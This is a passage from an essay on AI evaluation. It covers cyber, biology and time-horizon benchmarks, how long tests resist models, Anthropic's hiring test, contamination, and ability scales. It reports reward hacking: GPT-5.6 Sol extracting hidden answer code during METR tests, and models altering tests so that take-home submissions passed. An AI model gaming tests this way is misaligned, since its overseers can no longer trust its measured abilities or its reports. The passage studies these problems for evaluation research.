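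That conclusion is hard to reconcile with AISI's result for the same model. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", and nobody was defending Zero Energy while the model worked. Still, anyone who had used Irregular's finding to rule out attacks on well-secured networks would have had to narrow that claim by December.

A saturated cyber test can also become hard again if its designers replace the questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. The difference between old and new flaws matters for a rule-out argument, because attackers can use old flaws on any unpatched system.

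### Biology questions and laboratory work

Testers have even less freedom in biology, since they can't ask a model to help make a dangerous virus and see what happens. They have mostly used written questions as a proxy.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published one of the best-known sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in March 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The designers left out the most sensitive material and asked about related knowledge instead. In their paper, GPT-4, by then a year old, scored about 82% on the biology questions. Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) put the expert baseline at about 60%, so a widely available model had already passed expert level when the test was published.

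The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, was meant to come closer to laboratory practice. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems that virologists run into during experiments. The designers tried to choose questions that a web search wouldn't answer. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

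The scoring makes that gap look wider than it is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. If there are five statements and the judgments are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets about 22% of the questions right, and someone who does so 85% of the time gets about 44%. On these assumptions, o3's doubled score corresponds to an improvement of about 11 points on each statement, which is still impressive against specialists.

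Neither test shows whether a model can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The research group Active Site and its collaborators tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, which together stood in for more dangerous work.

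The models made no clear difference. Four participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five participants without them (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered the novices or more than doubled their chance of success.

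A second study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

The studies suggest that the written tests measured real knowledge that models could pass on to a novice, but that the main obstacle in the lab was probably hands-on skill rather than knowledge. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, since the trial took a summer to run and months more to publish, and a model that can watch and correct a beginner's technique might help much more.

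### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR tests whether models can do long technical tasks alone, partly because a model that could automate AI research might speed up the development of its successors. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate. A model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

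P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take h = 2 hours and k = 1. The model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model's results can vary widely across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human times come from capable people who were new to the project.

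To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything, its success curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the data give little indication of where. Most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR added more tasks, but reported in February that even the expanded set was nearly saturated (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

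The next problem was cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
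|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR's judgement may well have been right, but it relied on different evidence from what the test was built to provide. A trend can't rule out a jump like the one from Sol to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

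Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans adds to the problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable: taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error is tolerable for tracking progress, because it affects every model, but not for a developer who wants to show that one model is below a fixed threshold.

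AISI calculates a similar horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, and has kept it measurable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the limit. Without the limit, AISI found that success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the published figures therefore understate what a model can do for an attacker who uses more tokens.

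In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement was also becoming more difficult. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). So models still lagged people in at least one relevant skill, though METR's researchers had to score it themselves instead of using an automatic check.

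### What developers relied on instead

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it said publicly that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for the model, although it had been possible for earlier models.

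OpenAI made the same choice that July. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, the report it published with the release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High capability in biology and turned on the matching safeguards.

Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its main danger thresholds. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it took precautions. For hacking, it still had a harder test. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, it said the model had solved nearly all the hard challenges in an older set but had completed none in a newer set from start to finish.

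Precaution is easier when the next safeguards already exist and aren't too burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic faced a harder case with Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. According to the system card, those tests no longer helped to rule out the next level of autonomy, ASL-4. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

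These employees had probably seen far more of the model's real work than any benchmark could cover. But the sixteen work at the same company and use the same model, so their judgements aren't independent, and they have a stake in the answer. Outsiders also can't reproduce those judgements the way they could rerun a benchmark.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI no longer argued that its model lacked the dangerous ability. It said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched that model in November, and AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both models.

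The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards. OpenAI listed monitoring of the model's full activity, including its reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. On a set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, according to OpenAI. This argument also depends on failed attempts, in this case by the people and programs trying to break the safeguards, and they too may not have tried hard enough.

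Outside assessors can examine evidence that no benchmark contains, if a developer gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it.

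## How long the tests lasted

The table gives dates for thirteen tests from the earlier sections, in order of publication. A plus sign marks a test that was still unbeaten at its last published result. Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 of FrontierMath had neither a stated bar nor a human baseline, so their end point is saturation.

| Test | Published | Why machines should struggle | Bar | Bar met | Lifetime |
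|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's CAPTCHA | 2000 | Programs can't read distorted words | A program passes often | 2002 | About 2 years |
| Havannah | Autumn 2002 | Hard to judge who is ahead | One win in ten games | October 2012 | 10 years |
| Arimaa | Late 2002 | Too many moves to search | Beat three strong players | April 2015 | 12 years |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | Pronouns take common sense | Human accuracy, about 92% | November 2019 | 8–9 years |
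| SWAG | August 2018 | Filtered against simple classifiers | One expert's 85% | October 2018 | 2 months |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | Filtered against BERT | People's 95.6% | March 2023 | 3 years 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Every puzzle has a new rule | 85% | December 2024 | 5 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Leading models had failed the questions | Saturation | Not met | 21+ months |
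| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | New rules with more parts | 85% | June 2026 | 15 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | A web search won't find lab know-how | Experts' 22.1% | At publication | 0 |
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | Puzzles take sight and manipulation | People's 93.3% | Not met | 16+ months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Unpublished research-level problems | Saturation | September 2026 | 14 months |
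| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Human action efficiency | September 2026 | 162 days |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. The winning scores on the Winograd schemas and HellaSwag were 2 points and 0.3 points below the human scores, which is close enough to count as matching them. Syed (2015) dates his prize offer to the 2003 journal paper, and counting from then would shorten Arimaa's lifetime by a few months. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 passed 85% only by spending far more than the rules allowed.

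The ARC-AGI-3 entry is the most disputable, because it counts the result ARC Prize measured with OpenAI's own memory features, and no model has met the bar in the standard harness.

The table omits AISI's cyber ranges because they have no clear launch date. This probably makes it slightly too favourable to designers, since Zero Energy was solved much sooner than AISI had expected.

### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

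The ARC-AGI series is the best evidence that newer tests last less time. Largely the same people designed all three versions to test the same ability, and they designed each new version knowing what had beaten the previous one. The three versions lasted 61, 15 and 5 months.

SWAG, the obvious counterexample, lasted two months in 2018, less than any version of ARC-AGI, and its successor HellaSwag lasted 23 times as long. The two-month figure depends on using a single expert as the bar instead of a group of five, but SWAG's designers still published a replacement within nine months. Yahoo's CAPTCHA was also beaten fairly quickly, at least a decade before Arimaa and Havannah were.

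Comparing averages across the whole table is misleading. The seven tests published before 2020 had a median lifetime of five years, while none of the four beaten tests published since 2025 lasted longer than 15 months. However, a test published in January 2025 has existed for less than two years, so if it has been beaten, it must have been beaten quickly. Even if half of 2025's tests last a decade, every lifetime we can compute for them today will be short.

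A fairer comparison is whether each test lasted more than 15 months. Six of the seven older tests did, as did two of the five published between January and July 2025. This count leaves out ARC-AGI-3 because other tests from 2026 haven't had 15 months yet, and including only the one that has already been beaten would bias the comparison. The gap is big, but with only twelve tests it isn't strong evidence. If publication date had no effect, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

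I think test lifetimes have probably shortened, in large part because more effort now goes into solving the tests. A handful of programmers worked on Arimaa in their spare time, whereas companies with billions of dollars now routinely run ARC-AGI on their new models. Luck in timing also matters. SWAG came out two months before BERT, and a test published just after a major new method might have lasted years longer.

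### Counting the tests that still stand

The eleven beaten tests lasted about four years on average, with a median of two years. Both figures leave out the tests that nobody has beaten, which statisticians call *censored observations*. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has lasted at least 21 months, but we don't know how long it will last. Dropping it or entering it as 21 months biases the average downwards.

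The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the share of tests that last beyond time t as

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the product runs over the times at which tests fell, dᵢ is the number that fell at that time, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. For the table it works like this:

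1. All thirteen tests start under observation. Five of them fell within 15 months, so 8/13, or 62%, lasted longer.
2. Open CaptchaWorld leaves the calculation at 16 months and Humanity's Last Exam at 21, without counting as defeats.
3. Six tests remain. Yahoo's CAPTCHA fell after about two years, which multiplies the estimate by 5/6 and brings it to 51%.
4. Nothing else fell until HellaSwag, at 3 years and 10 months, which brings the estimate down to 41%.

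An estimated 51% of such tests should last three years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 80%. Treating ARC-AGI-3 as unbeaten, based on results from the standard harness, would raise that estimate to 56%. The estimated median lifetime is 3 years and 10 months, nearly double the median of the beaten tests alone. Including just two unbeaten tests caused that increase, so it reflects the small sample more than it reflects AI.

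Even that interval is too narrow. The thirteen tests were hand-picked, so they probably over-represent tests that machines have beaten. They also aren't independent, since one model, GPT-6 Astra, beat both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 in the same month.

The most serious problem is that the estimate relies entirely on tests published before 2020 for anything beyond 21 months. The method assumes that Humanity's Last Exam, having lasted this long, is as likely to be beaten in its third year as HellaSwag was in 2021. If progress has sped up since then, the estimate is too long. It is therefore unsuitable for predicting how long a new test will last.

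The measured lifetime of a test also depends on the end date we choose. We left two of the newer CAPTCHA designs, the motion puzzles and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, out of the table because their only published results date from their launch. We didn't count them as unbeaten until today just because nobody has announced a defeat, since it's possible that nobody has tried them on the latest models. Neither has published results for GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

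### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

The study by Akhtar and colleagues has a much larger sample, but it records how many benchmarks no longer separated the top five models at one point in time, not when each stopped doing so. Of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 scored 0.9 or more on the index.

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers fitted a regression with many properties at once, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

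The way the benchmarks were chosen may have hidden some of the effect of age. Most candidates came from AI developers' own reports and had to appear in at least five of them. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every model passes easily, so the old benchmarks in the sample are probably unusually durable. The 42.9% figure probably understates the share of benchmarks that saturate within two years, because some in that group were only months old.

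The finding about size needs more caution, because the number of questions, n, is part of the index, exp(−R²). It enters through the standard error used to calculate R:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. Suppose these are 90% and 86%. With 400 questions the index is 0.86, which counts as highly saturated. With 10,000 questions and exactly the same scores, it is 0.47, which doesn't.

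So larger tests would come out as less saturated even if models bunched together on them just as tightly. There is some justification for this, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. But part of the reported effect of size follows from the definition, and that part gives no reason to think that adding questions would keep a test *hard* for longer. Akhtar and colleagues also computed a version of the index that ignores size, and it ranked the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.88). Running the regression on that version would be a better check of whether size matters.

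The other design choices made little difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, but expert-written tests held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The four private test sets were too few to reveal an advantage. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect one saturated private test instead of two.

Regular updates don't guarantee protection either. LiveBench replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet its index was 0.99, with the top models scoring around 79%. This is stagnation in the paper's sense, because scores could still have risen well above that level.

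### What still resisted at the end of 2026

Most of the tests on which the newest models still do badly are samples of ordinary paid work. Their designers didn't need a theory of what machines lack, because models turned out to do many professional jobs poorly.

The lowest recent score is on DAYJOB: Tax, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI. It has 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files, covering personal returns, partnerships, estates and international tax. Agents have to go through a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

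An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a grading rubric, so the score is a poor guide to how close a model is to succeeding. If each assignment had 40 independent points and a pass took 38 of them, a model that got each point right 87% of the time would pass about 9% of assignments, while one that got each point right 95% of the time would pass 68%. Strict grading is reasonable for tax, where one error can spoil a return, but it means a modest improvement could raise the score sharply.

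Scores on Surge AI's healthcare benchmark have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.4%, and the two models came out less than two months apart. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 48.3%, up from 22% for Opus 5. The best score on the finance benchmark is 42.5%.

The Remote Labor Index tests machines on freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and took them a median of 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators compare each result with the paid professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

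*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a success rate of 2.5% for the best agent. Import AI (2026) put the record at 16.1% the following July, and the leaderboard now puts it at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from a more generous test. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes larger budgets, more professional software and a second agent that criticises the first one's work. But the leaderboard has no result for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what models can already do.

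The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

It is also unclear what score would count as human level. A second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, so that score is presumably well below 100%.

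Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 longer professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, and the fifth-best model has 41.8%. Those scores give 0.96 on the saturation index, so the test would count as very highly saturated even though every model fails more than half the time. This is another case of stagnation, and a good reason to look at the scores before the index.

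The Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are hard, though they were not designed as obstacles. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on the benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but pointed out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence that a machine could do real jobs, which often include working out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires talking to a client.

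Most of the surviving tests that designers built to resist machines are CAPTCHAs, such as the motion puzzles and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. FrontierMath Erdős also survives, with most of its problems still unsolved, but Erdős posed those problems because he wanted the answers, not to resist machines.

Physical work hardly appears in this record. None of the thirteen tests in the table requires a robot, and the Remote Labor Index excludes manual labour. The 2025 laboratory trial comes closest, but people did the hands-on work.

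## Why the designers' theories of difficulty failed

When machines beat these tests, they usually used methods that the designers had underestimated or never considered. Five errors by the designers explain much of this, and many of the tests involved more than one.

### Five errors

Some designers looked at how people do a task and assumed that a machine would have to do it the same way. Levesque expected programs to need common sense to resolve pronouns because readers seem to use it. Newell made a similar assumption about chess. FrontierMath treated the weeks an expert would need as a sign of difficulty, although a model may already know the one result the expert lacks. An ability that people use to solve a problem is sufficient for solving it but may not be necessary.

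Other designers built tasks around the weaknesses of the techniques of their day. Syed gave Arimaa too many possible moves for the search programs of 2002, but better move ordering overcame that obstacle. SWAG's creators removed the clues that simple classifiers could detect, but BERT found others within two months. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until they could reason before answering. Designers can only try a test on programs that exist, so some such failures are unavoidable, but it is a mistake to treat the limits of those programs as the limits of machines in general.

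Designers also treated narrow tasks as proxies for broad abilities. Kocijan and colleagues recall believing that a program that knew enough to solve Winograd schemas would also know much more, and would have some way of learning the rest. Human abilities tend to occur together, so this would be a fair guess about a person, but Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else. In biology, o3 beat virologists on written questions, but a trial the same year found no clear benefit to novices who used models in the laboratory.

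Tests built by selecting tasks that models fail can look harder than they are. The judges of the Inverse Scaling Prize picked tasks on which larger models did worse, and most of those trends reversed in a still larger model. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam kept questions with wrong answer keys along with hard ones. Many of the FrontierMath problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 probably had wrong answer keys too.

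Finally, nearly every designer wanted answers that were simple to grade, which gives developers a clear target. A model can attempt millions of similar questions while a program marks them, and the developer can train it on the attempts that worked. Training on WinoGrande's questions produced the winning score on the Winograd schemas, and NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC contest with the help of computer-generated puzzles. But a test that is simple to grade can still stay hard for machines. In the motion CAPTCHAs, visitors only have to choose one of six options, and no published result beats these tests.

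These errors cause different problems. Designers who assumed machines would use a human method or a current technique expected their tests to last longer than they did. A narrow proxy makes a machine's success less meaningful than the designer promised, though it doesn't make the test fall sooner. Filtering makes the starting scores lower than they should be, and simple grading helps developers raise them quickly.

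### A hiring test that Claude kept beating

Tristan Hume, who helps lead a team at Anthropic that makes AI software run faster, made several of these errors in turn while designing a take-home test for job applicants. He describes them candidly in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Anthropic, January 2026). About 1,000 people took the original version of the test.

Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip can run several instructions in one cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once, so doing well means finding work that can run in parallel. Hume let applicants use AI, as they would on the job, because he thought longer problems were harder for AI to solve completely.

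| Version | Why Hume expected it to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 hours, from early 2024 | Long problems are harder for AI to finish | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants in 2025 |
| Second version, 2 hours | It started where Opus 4 had struggled and rewarded clever insights | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score |
| Data-rearranging problem, never used | It came from one of the trickiest optimisations he had done at work | Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think |
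| Programming puzzles, in use by January 2026 | They are unlike ordinary programming | Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried first |

Hume cut the time limit to two hours because the longer test was causing scheduling delays, not because of AI. The change probably favoured Claude anyway, since people typically spend half of a two-hour test understanding the problem.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score for the second version in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick it had missed. Within two hours it had equalled the best human result, which came from an applicant who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. A tester who had accepted its first answer would have underestimated the model.

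Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone. Hume worried that Claude worked so fast that applicants would spend the test trying to catch up with it, and might do best by just watching it.

For his next attempt, Hume adapted a problem from his own work, which involved rearranging a grid of numbers without causing memory conflicts. Claude avoided the problem by rearranging the whole calculation. Hume blocked that approach, and Claude solved the intended problem once he let it think for longer. Hume had judged the difficulty by what it took him to work out a solution from first principles, but many engineers had struggled with similar problems, so Claude had plenty of relevant training data.

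Hume then turned to puzzles inspired by Zachtronics games such as Shenzhen I/O, in which players write programs with a tiny, awkward set of instructions. Applicants have to use as few instructions as possible, and they get no debugging tools, so they must decide whether to build their own. Colleagues with less experience of the puzzles than Hume could still outperform Opus 4.5, and applicants' early scores matched the quality of their past work.

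Unfamiliar problems still distinguished people from Claude when realistic ones no longer did. Hume regretted losing the realism. His team's work had shifted towards difficult debugging, system design and checking that programs were correct, but he found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time. Because he needed a short test with clear grading, he ended up with one that was less like the job he was hiring for.

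Hume's puzzles rest on a theory much like Chollet's, that machines struggle with what is new to them. They also share a weakness with filtered tests, because he chose them after seeing one model fail. He reported results only for Opus 4.5, which newer models have long overtaken, and wrote that he was curious how long the puzzles would last.

People also did better than models when given unlimited time, at least in January 2026. Opus 4.5's best result on the original problem was 1,363 cycles, after many hours in an improved harness. The best human result was substantially lower, but Anthropic didn't disclose the exact figure. Simple grading caused trouble soon after the company released the problem to the public. According to documentation on Mintlify, every first-day submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had altered the tests.

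Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the page for a community leaderboard, now lists a score of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour run. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this beats the human record, because that record isn't public. Fable 5 came out after the problem became public, so it might have trained on other people's solutions.

Another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, stopped giving coding interviews that October because Claude did better than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Rieseberg has led engineering on Claude's apps.

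### Contamination, harnesses and targeted training

Perhaps the designers' theories were sound and developers got around the tests. Models may have been exposed to the questions, run in specially built harnesses or trained on close imitations of the test. Each explanation predicts different results, so researchers can partly tell them apart.

If contamination explains a high score, the score should fall on questions the model can't have seen. Sometimes it does. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on a version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws, though those may also have been harder. In other cases, withheld questions made little difference. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% on unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and OpenAI's models did no better on the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see than on the others.

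Anthropic measured the effect of leaked answers more directly when it corrected its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had run as a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic found 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%, though Anthropic could correct only for the leaks it detected.

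Problems that nobody had solved are stronger evidence, because there was no answer to leak. Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture is one example. Hume's data-rearranging problem falls in between, because the exact problem was new but Claude had learned useful techniques from similar ones. Its training data gave it that advantage, but human engineers also gain expertise by learning from similar problems.

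Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results show that harnesses affect scores. On Paradigm's leaderboard, GLM 5.2's result fell from 1,990 cycles after a single three-hour run to 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated attempts. But Astra did much better than Sol when both used ARC Prize's standard harness, so the harness can't explain that difference.

Targeted training is harder to rule out, because a model can train on questions like those in a private test without seeing the test itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so targeted training is plausible but unproven.

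The best check is a task that needs the same ability but looks different. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one, a game in which the player must explore, collect three keys and open three locks. Its author had been testing models on it since April 2026, and in August Opus 5 became the first to finish. This result is consistent with a real gain in exploration. But it comes from one person's game, and the author had changed the harness the night before, which may explain part of the improvement.

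Some smaller models show the opposite pattern, scoring high on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and very low on ARC-AGI-3's games. Practice on grid puzzles could explain the gap, but the games also require exploration and planning, which may be harder for a small model.

If targeted training were the main reason benchmarks saturate, the most popular ones should saturate fastest. After accounting for benchmark age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either citations or the number of developers' reports that used a benchmark. This is only weak evidence against targeted training as the main reason, because most of the 60 benchmarks they studied were already widely used.

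Contamination, harnesses and practice probably explain much of the size and timing of particular jumps in scores. They don't explain why the leading models also improved on unsolved mathematics and on AISI's simulated networks. The models' abilities really did improve, and simple grading made some of those improvements easier to achieve.

### Rating questions by what they demand

A better theory might describe what each question requires instead of guessing what machines lack. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this with 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Ten easy additions, marked all or nothing, take longer than one and are harder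 to get right, but they require no more mathematical skill.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.94 with those five people agreed on. The researchers also recorded how easily someone could guess each answer.

They then estimated the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they took the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating than that one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, which can be written in simplified form as

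P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

where d is the question's demand, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1.5, it would answer about 88% of level-3 questions correctly and 26% of level-5 ones.

An ability estimated this way depends less on the mix of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If a designer repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two make different demands. Designers could have used ratings like these to notice when a narrow proxy tested something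 other than what they intended.

But the method doesn't fully solve the problem of selected failures. If a designer keeps only the level-3 questions that a model happened to miss, they are still level-3 questions, but the model will do badly at that level and its estimated ability will fall. Zhou and colleagues seem aware of this, since they propose adding "less adversarial versions" of questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

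They trained a simple statistical model on the demand ratings to predict success on new questions, and measured its accuracy with AUROC. If one question the language model got right and one it got wrong are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the statistical model gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Source of the new questions | Demand ratings | Llama model trained on the question text | Averaged word representations |
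|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the predictor had trained on | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted models' performance no better than a trained Llama model did, but on unfamiliar tasks they predicted it better. Unfamiliar tasks matter most for a theory of difficulty, because a designer wants to know how models will do on a test that doesn't exist yet.

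According to Microsoft's summary, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This may be a loose description of the AUROC values in the 2025 paper, which aren't percentages of correct predictions. For those two models, the values were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

The predictions were worse for reasoning models. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The difficulty scales have no upper limit, but the questions only go up to a certain level, and o1 got 84% of them right. To fit each curve, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the total weight. For a model that answers nearly every level-5 question correctly,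 the estimated ability would depend heavily on that assumption. METR's time horizon has the same weakness when a model fails few or none of the tasks.

The scales also cover only text, and the questions hardly test whether a model can act over many steps. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of ratings for questions at level 5 and above, and new scales for other kinds of task.

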